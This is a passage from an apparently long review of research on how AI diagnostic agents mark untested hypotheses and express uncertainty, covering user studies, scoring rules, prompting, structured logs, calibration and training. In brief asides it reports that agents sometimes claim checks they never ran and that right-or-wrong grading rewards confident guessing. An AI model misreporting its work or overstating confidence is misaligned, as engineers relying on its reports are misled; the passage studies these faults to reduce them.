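An agent's report may contain solid observations and a weak conclusion, so it seems sensible to mark each part separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people in the United States, most of them graduates and none in medical jobs. The task was similar to the one Kim and colleagues used, with eight medical questions and an AI that was wrong on half of them. Every group read the same answers, but the display differed:

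- one group saw no uncertainty information;
- one saw a single percentage for the whole answer, drawn as a bar;
- one saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage;
- one saw individual words shaded in red, with darker red for words the model had been less sure of choosing.

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% in the group without markings. The researchers suggest that the shading reassured people about the rest of the answer. If so, an unshaded phrase such as "database overload" could look approved just because the model gave those words a high probability. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

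The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. Compared with the group without markings, people who saw it clicked a source link for fewer questions (32% vs. 56%) and searched the web for fewer (25% vs. 34%). They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram instead of outside evidence. That would be a poor substitute in a diagnosis, because the same model produced both the claim and the percentages.

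None of the displays measurably improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The displayed percentages were often too high, and many people who checked still didn't find the right answer. One participant reported verifying answers carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

The experiment can't show that the size of the marked unit caused these differences, because the diagram showed the model's arguments as well as its uncertainty, and the shading and the percentages were based on different sources of confidence. A plain list with "tested" or "not tested" beside each claim might affect readers quite differently.

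### Markers that say what nobody has tested

All the markers in these experiments expressed how sure the model was, not which checks had been done, and none of the tasks involved finding a fault. The experiments therefore don't show how an engineer would react to a marker such as "not yet compared with the old release", and any prediction has to rest on indirect evidence.

There is some reason to think that marking evidential status would help. Kim's participants had to guess why the system was unsure, and such a marker gives the reason. It also shows what to check next, which matters because the participants in two of these experiments often had no way to turn doubt into a better answer.

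*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It describes a system that picks out the doubtful parts of a long AI answer, ranks them by how much attention they deserve, and explains what is doubtful about each and what the reader could do about it. In a study, 18 people had limited resources for checking an answer before handing it on, a problem similar to that of an engineer taking over an incident. They checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding with U-Lens than with a display of plain confidence cues. But the study was small, and U-Lens added ranking and guidance as well as reasons, so the benefit may not come from the reasons alone.

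A tidy list of completed checks could also reduce outside checking, as the diagram of the AI's reasoning did. Readers might accept "tested" without asking what the test was, even though agents sometimes report checks they never made, as earlier sections described. If every claim in a report is marked "not yet tested", readers may learn to skip the phrase, as Japanese readers seem to discount common hedges.

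A fairly simple experiment could test directly how engineers respond to these markers. Researchers could give engineers the same incident report in one of four versions: with a likelihood phrase, with a statement of what nobody has tested, with both, or with neither. They could then record how far the engineers trusted the diagnosis, whether they ran the test that separates the leading causes, and whether they chose the right repair. Half of the diagnoses should be correct, so that researchers could also see whether engineers waste time checking correct ones.

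### Numbers or words

The main argument for numbers is that readers disagree about what probability a phrase conveys, while "70%" is explicit. Numbers also avoid some translation problems, and a team can use them directly in calculations such as Bayes' rule. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. In medicine and intelligence work, where a misunderstanding can do serious harm, speakers often prefer numbers too.

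One argument against numbers is that they can look more exact than they are. For example, the web team's 84% for database overload rested on rough estimates. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people usually treat round numbers as approximate, so "about 80%" would mislead less than "84%". Readers who are uncomfortable with numbers may misunderstand either. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, some people didn't know where the AI's percentages came from, and some noticed that poor answers had high percentages.

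A percentage also helps readers only if the model's estimate is accurate, and the evidence on that is mixed. Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the measures they compared, and that the models favoured multiples of five. But when Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with an ordinary prompt, its percentages separated right answers from wrong ones better than its wording did on all three question sets. Neither format is reliably better for every model, so a team would have to test its own model.

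A model can also combine words and numbers, as in "probably database overload (roughly 65 to 85%)". The 24-country survey supports this format, at least for climate reports. The words are quick to read, and the range limits how far people can misread them.

Even a well-calibrated range leaves out evidential status, so the agent has to state that separately.

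## Getting a model to mark its hypotheses

Writing "not yet tested" takes an agent no extra time, but models often leave such markers out, partly because of how developers train and grade these models.

### Why guessing pays

Take a benchmark that gives one point for the right cause and nothing for a wrong cause or for "not known". An agent that is 30% sure of database overload can expect 0.3 points if it names overload and 0 if it admits that it doesn't know. Guessing is the better strategy however unsure the agent is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this argument about benchmarks in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and suggested deducting points for wrong answers. If a benchmark announces a threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, an agent whose chance of being right is p can expect this score from answering:

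p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The result is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so the agent that is 30% sure would lose an average of 1.8 points by guessing. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an account of a system that investigates outages at Meta, cites the reward for guessing as one reason why telling a model to be cautious isn't enough.

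The penalty affects whether a model answers, but not how it words the answer. A grader that checks only the named cause gives "The cause is database overload" and "The cause is probably database overload" the same mark. An AI judge may give the unhedged version a higher mark. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that such judges were biased against answers with epistemic markers, especially markers of doubt. Developers also use AI judges during training, so this bias can teach a model to leave out hedges.

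Yona and colleagues add two causes. Models first learn from internet text that mostly sounds authoritative, so they see few examples of doubt. There is also growing evidence that a model's sense of its own uncertainty is fairly accurate after this stage, and that later training to follow instructions makes it overconfident.

### Asking for markers in the prompt

The easiest way to get a model to mark its hypotheses is to instruct it to. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of instruction on 16 models from 2024 and early 2025, using ten sets of questions. With no instruction, the models' average cMFG scores, which measure how well a model's wording matches its confidence, were between 0.36 and 0.54. A plain request to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and the exact wording of the request made little difference.

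The paper's method has a second model write a longer instruction. One version tells the model to reflect on its confidence before answering, and another describes the model as an agent that is good at sensing how sure it is. The most effective version combines that description with examples of hedging phrases. It raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and up to 0.24 compared with the plain request, with little change in accuracy. Human raters preferred its answers to those from the plain request 83% of the time.

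The researchers also removed the description and kept only the phrases. The table gives cMFG scores on questions about obscure people and works. A range means the two models that wrote the instructions gave slightly different results.

| Model | Plain request | Hedging phrases only | Phrases and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
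| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The phrases alone produced between half and four fifths of the improvement, so a team could get much of the benefit by giving its model a list of suitable phrases.

These scores don't prove that the models put their hedges in the right places. A model that hedged every answer with a phrase meaning even odds would score 0.75, as high as any model in the table. The raters' preference suggests that the models' hedges were better placed than that.

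Two published techniques for bringing a model's confidence closer to its accuracy made the wording worse, reducing cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29 in the four models tested. A team that adopts such a technique should check the wording separately.

*MetaFaith* prompts the model to state how sure it is. For a diagnosis, the prompt should also have the agent state which causes it has tested and how. Results from the guarded prompt for clinical summaries suggest that this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

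### Making the agent keep a record

A model told to mark its hypotheses may no longer follow that instruction by the time it writes its report. The software around the model can instead make it record each hypothesis as it works, along with the evidence for and against it, a prediction and a test, much as in Zeller's logbook.

Marozzo and Liò built their agent for mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults this way. It has three roles, which all use the same language model: an interviewer, a list-keeper and a challenger. An investigation runs as follows:

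1. The agent separates what the user saw from what the user thinks is wrong. The user's theory can go on the list of hypotheses, but it doesn't count as evidence.
2. The interviewer questions the user, one question at a time, and names a cause.
3. The list-keeper, working only from the user's first description, lists possible causes and gives each a weight. It adds an "other cause" entry for anything missing.
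4. The list-keeper then goes through the user's answers in order. Before it considers each one, the challenger names an observation that would count against the leading hypothesis.
5. The list-keeper adjusts the weights. If the user didn't know the answer, the weights stay the same. It can add a new cause only by quoting an answer that supports it.
6. The agent compares the interviewer's diagnosis with the list-keeper's. If they differ, the challenger asks a question that should separate them. If they agree, it looks for a rival that no answer has yet challenged.
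7. The agent reports the interviewer's diagnosis, unless a quoted observation favours the list-keeper's and a separate check confirms this. The log keeps the alternatives that are still open.

The adjustment in step 5 resembles Bayes' rule:

new weight = (old weight × factor) / (sum of old weight × factor over all causes)

The factor is higher for causes that fit the answer better, but the software limits the ratio between any two factors to two, so one answer can't settle the diagnosis. Suppose a pump won't start, and the weights are 0.4 for a worn capacitor, 0.4 for a faulty pressure switch and 0.2 for a jammed motor. The user reports a hum, which suggests that the motor has power and counts against the switch. With a factor of 0.5 for the switch and 1 for the others, the new weights are 0.50 for the capacitor, 0.25 for the switch and 0.25 for the jammed motor. The capacitor still has twice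 the weight of the jammed motor because a hum fits both, so the next question has to distinguish between them. Marozzo and Liò warn that the weights are not calibrated probabilities, and a report shouldn't present 0.50 as "50% likely".

The test of the agent used 100 cases from technical forums, with a model playing the user. A diagnosis scored 100 if it named the right part and the right failure, and about 75 if it named only the right subsystem. The agent averaged 79.2, compared with 72.8 for the same model asking questions without the record and 67.3 for the model answering immediately. The 95% ranges for the first two scores overlap, but the agent also led by 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 ran the investigation. In the main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash investigated, played the user and graded the answers. Nobody checked whether the solutions reported in the forums were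 right.

Removing the challenger's critique lowered the agent's score to 74.0, while removing the weight adjustments lowered it only to 78.5. Listing rival hypotheses and looking for evidence against the leading one seems to have helped more than adjusting the weights.

A perfect judge choosing from the causes the agent had listed would have scored 89.2, ten points more than the agent did. The agent sometimes listed a better explanation than the one it chose, which is a good reason to show readers the whole list.

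The separation in step 1 only partly worked. The researchers added a plausible but wrong theory to the user's message in ten cases, and the agent adopted it in two. Keeping the record also takes time. Ten technically trained people who tried the agent rated it 4.5 out of 5 for trust and 3.0 for time efficiency, compared with 2.9 and 4.8 for the model that answered immediately.

### Fixing the prediction before looking

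An agent that makes its predictions after seeing the evidence can choose ones that already fit. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure designed to prevent this, though it checks actions rather than diagnoses. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent's checks of the amount and the guest list both support its planned split, which is wrong because the agent missed a message in which one guest cancelled.

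Under their procedure, the agent must complete three steps before it changes anything. First, it states what the action should achieve. Next, without looking anything up, it lists specific ways the action could be wrong, such as "someone on the guest list didn't come". Finally, it searches for evidence and marks every suspicion as true, false or impossible to settle yet. If any suspicion is true, the agent drops the action and plans a new one.

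The procedure completed 84.7% of 417 difficult tasks in simulated phone and web applications, compared with 69.8% for the best alternative. The researchers then turned off the model's extended reasoning and varied two features separately.

| Question the agent asks | Answers written down before testing | Answers formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
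| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors helped only when the agent wrote down the possible errors first. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model that raises and checks doubts at the same time tends to raise doubts that look easy to resolve. With three of the four models they tried, an agent that listed possible errors before checking for them completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an agent without checks, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost.

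The agent investigating the web service could use the same order. Before opening another graph, it could write, "If database overload is the cause, pages that don't use the database should load normally." If those pages time out too, the agent has a written prediction that failed. Oh and colleagues let an action go ahead when a suspicion can't be settled beforehand. That rule would have to change for diagnosis, because a cause with an unsettled rival explanation is still a hypothesis, and the report should name the rival.

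### Arguments against, and failed searches

Two other systems add further requirements to the record. In *FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025), a model looks for the faults behind failed checks of computer chip designs. It has to give at least two arguments each way on whether a suspicious signal is at fault. In one case, a model without this requirement found that a signal behaved as the code specified and reported no bug. With the requirement, it found that the logic in the code itself was reversed.

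The overall benefit was small. The first suggested repair worked in 71.1% of cases with the two-sided arguments and 63.2% without them, a difference of three cases out of 38. Within five attempts, both versions repaired the same share. The system's sample report usefully lists evidence against its leading hypothesis, but its confidence figures are hard to interpret. It gives 48.5% to one hypothesis and 46.9% to another, and both attribute the fault to the same signal, so a reader can't tell whether the hypotheses are alternatives or whether their percentages should be added together.

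Meta's Diviner labels each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and links it to observations. It also records how each search ended, so a failed search can't be counted as evidence that an error never occurred. If an agent searches the right logs for the right period and finds no connection errors, that may count against a network fault, but if the search times out, the agent has learned nothing about the network. Before Diviner gives a conclusion, a reviewing agent checks the cited evidence and turns unsupported claims into questions for further investigation. If time runs out, the system returns a partial result that lists what is still unresolved.

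Ghosh and colleagues at Meta report that Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations they scored and a useful direction in 60%. It averaged 80% for supporting claims with evidence, so the labels and the reviewer didn't remove every unsupported claim.

### Adding the hedges afterwards

A team that can't change how an agent works can still edit its answers. Rewriting often removes hedges, as the clinical summaries showed, but *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to add them.

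In the version that worked best, their software estimates the model's confidence, c, from 20 resampled answers. It then corrects this number using questions whose answers are known:

corrected confidence = σ(w × log(c / (1 − c)) + b)

The function σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The software chooses w and b to fit the model's past record. For example, if w is 0.5 and b is −0.4, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.67. The software looks up five phrases that convey about that level of confidence, and an editing model works suitable wording into the answer.

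With five openly available models, this reduced the wording's calibration error by an average of 45 to 59%, depending on the question set. A correction fitted on one set also reduced the error on the others by 30 to 62%. The method did better than asking the models to hedge or giving the editor the number without the phrases. But the researchers used other models, not people, to judge how confident the new wording sounded.

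The method needs more solved cases than a company with ten outages a year has. Yeh and colleagues also acknowledge that the result can only be as good as the confidence estimate. The editor has no information about which tests the agent ran, so it can add "probably" but not "nobody has compared this with the old release".

### Training the model

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained the models themselves to hedge. They asked each of three small open models 5,654 factual questions, ten times each. They estimated the model's confidence in each answer from the other nine, then chose a phrase to match: "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" up to 0.70, "quite likely" up to 0.80, "very likely" up to 0.90 and "certain" above that. Another model worked the phrase into the answer, and the researchers trained the original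 model on the rewritten answers.

The training data included all ten answers with only their wording changed, so the model should give each answer about as often as before. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training each model took about two and a half hours on a single processor.

| Version | cMFG across the three models |
|---|---|
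| Original model, ordinary prompt | 0.52–0.53 |
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.55–0.59 |
| Trained, with a fixed sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer | 0.59–0.73 |
| Trained, with the hedge inside the sentence | 0.71–0.79 |

The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions (0.76 and 0.77). As with *MetaFaith*, these scores are close to the 0.75 that a model could get by hedging everything equally. In the published examples, though, the phrases varied from "certain" to "unlikely".

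In one of them, the trained model was asked who directed the film *Two of Us* and replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The sentence matches the model's low confidence in its best guess, but it sounds as if the model had evidence against Elsley. An agent trained this way could write "Database overload is unlikely" about its leading hypothesis, and engineers would rule it out. "My best guess is database overload, but I have little evidence for it" would be clearer.

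At least 98% of the answers in that study contained a single claim. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, had earlier trained models on their own confidence and also got the best results with single-claim answers. A diagnostic report contains many claims, so these results may not carry over to it.

Reinforcement learning offers another approach. The model tries out answers, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. A reward can make honest wording the best strategy. Let c be the confidence that the wording conveys, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

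reward = 1 − (c − z)²

If a model has a 60% chance of being right, a flat statement (c = 1) scores 0.60 on average. "Probably" (c = 0.7) scores 0.75, and wording that conveys exactly 0.6 scores 0.76, the highest possible average. Under right-or-wrong grading, all three would average 0.60.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train how models word their answers. To choose phrases, the researchers sorted hedges by how confident people thought they sounded, in steps of 0.05. After training, the small model Llama 3.1 8B got faithfulness scores of 0.71 to 0.82 on answers in which its confidence was 0.2 or less. Without a hedge, those answers would score at most 0.2. The training and test questions came from the same collection, so this is weak evidence about other tasks.

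Yona and colleagues point out two risks in training a model to hedge. The training examples are fixed, but the model's knowledge changes during training, so a hedge that was right at first can later be wrong. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, instead of hedging when it is uncertain.

All these methods train a model to express how sure it is. Kwok and colleagues instead trained their data-system agent with rewards for inspecting the evidence. A developer could combine the two, for example by rewarding the agent for writing "established" only when its record contains a test that distinguished between the rival hypotheses. A checker such as FaithDetector might judge whether the record contains such a test, though its errors would then affect the training.

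### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published rules on expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The first edition, from 2024, suggested saying "I think" or "it might be" when the model's leading guess could well be wrong. It also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

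This ranking suits a factual question better than a diagnosis. It puts a confident right answer first even if the model guessed, so the agent that opened one graph would rank first whenever overload turned out to be the cause. It also ranks giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one, although a team can often use a clearly marked guess during an outage.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, acknowledging uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also lists honesty about what one did and didn't do among the standards of a good professional. That standard covers what evidence a claim rests on as well as how confident Claude is in it. The constitution also treats needless caveats as a fault.

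Such documents describe what a company is aiming for, not what its models always do, as the overconfident answers from Claude Opus 5 showed.

### A caveat on every line

A model can respond to any of these remedies by hedging everything. If an agent has checked five of the six statements in a report but writes "may" in all six, an engineer can't tell which one is the guess and has to recheck all six or none. Hedging an established finding can also lead someone to repeat a test that has already settled the matter.

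Yona and colleagues note that a model which hedges everything equally can still be well calibrated. Such a model can also get a cMFG of 0.75, so a developer who trains on that score alone may end up with one.

Yona and colleagues reply to developers who may worry that users dislike hedged answers by arguing that a hedge can flag just one line of code or one date and leave the rest of the answer plain. For a diagnosis, a reasonable rule is to state observations flatly and to hedge only where the agent can name what is missing. For example, it could write, "The database may be overloaded, but I have not compared its load with the backup schedule." It should delete "Outages can have many causes," because that sentence doesn't identify any missing evidence.

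### Prose hedges or fixed labels

An agent can mark a hypothesis with a sentence ("this is probably overload, but nobody has tested it") or with a label from a short list, such as "observed", "untested", "ruled out" and "established".

Labels have a fixed meaning, whereas the meaning of phrases such as "I think" and "probably" depends heavily on context, as Terranova and colleagues note. A program can read a label, and an empty field shows that the agent skipped a step. Yang and Wang's experiment with impossible engineering problems showed that models report flaws more often when a form has a place for them. Many models use different hedges at nearly the same confidence, so replacing hedges with a few clear categories may lose little information.

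In prose, a model can explain why it is unsure and what would resolve the doubt. Prose may also be easier for models to learn. Eikema and colleagues got higher scores with hedges inside the sentence than with a fixed sentence after it, perhaps because hedges inside the sentence read more naturally. A label can also hide a weak test, since an agent that tried its repair only on a mock client could truthfully choose "tested".

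A label giving a hypothesis's status works well with a sentence giving the reason for that status. No study has compared this combination with either format alone in a real diagnosis, so recommending it is a matter of judgment.

### The failing service, rewritten

The agent's original report was "The root cause is database overload." By now, the team has also rolled back the release and checked the certificates, with the results described earlier. A better report at this point would be:

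| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observations | The new release went live at 14:00. By 14:10, about one in five requests was timing out. Database load rose from shortly after 14:00 to near its maximum. The timeouts continued after we put the old release back on all five servers. |
| Leading hypothesis, untested | Database overload is probably causing the timeouts (roughly 65 to 85%). We have not changed the load on its own to see whether the timeouts change with it. We do not know what raised the load. |
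| Still possible | The new release, which may have altered data that the rollback did not restore. A scheduled backup, which we have not looked into. |
| Ruled out | An expired certificate. We checked the certificates, and they are valid. |
| Next test | Start two fresh copies of the database, one with half the original capacity and one with several times as much. Send half of the requests to each, from the same servers. If overload is the cause, only requests to the small copy should time out. If both time out at about the same rate, overload is not the cause. |

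The observations and the certificate check rest on evidence that anyone can look up again. The probability is largely a judgment, so the report gives a range that reflects the team's earlier estimates. Keeping the release on the list is also a judgment, based on how releases sometimes affect data.

Some research supports this layout. Marozzo and Liò's results support listing rival hypotheses and looking for evidence against the leading one. Oh and colleagues' findings support writing down the expected results before the test. The survey of climate reports in 24 countries supports putting a numerical range beside "probably". Nobody has yet measured whether engineers repair a service faster with a report like this one.

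Whoever passes the report on may keep only one line, so the agent should write that line itself: "Probably database overload (65 to 85%), not yet tested by changing the load alone; the new release is still possible."
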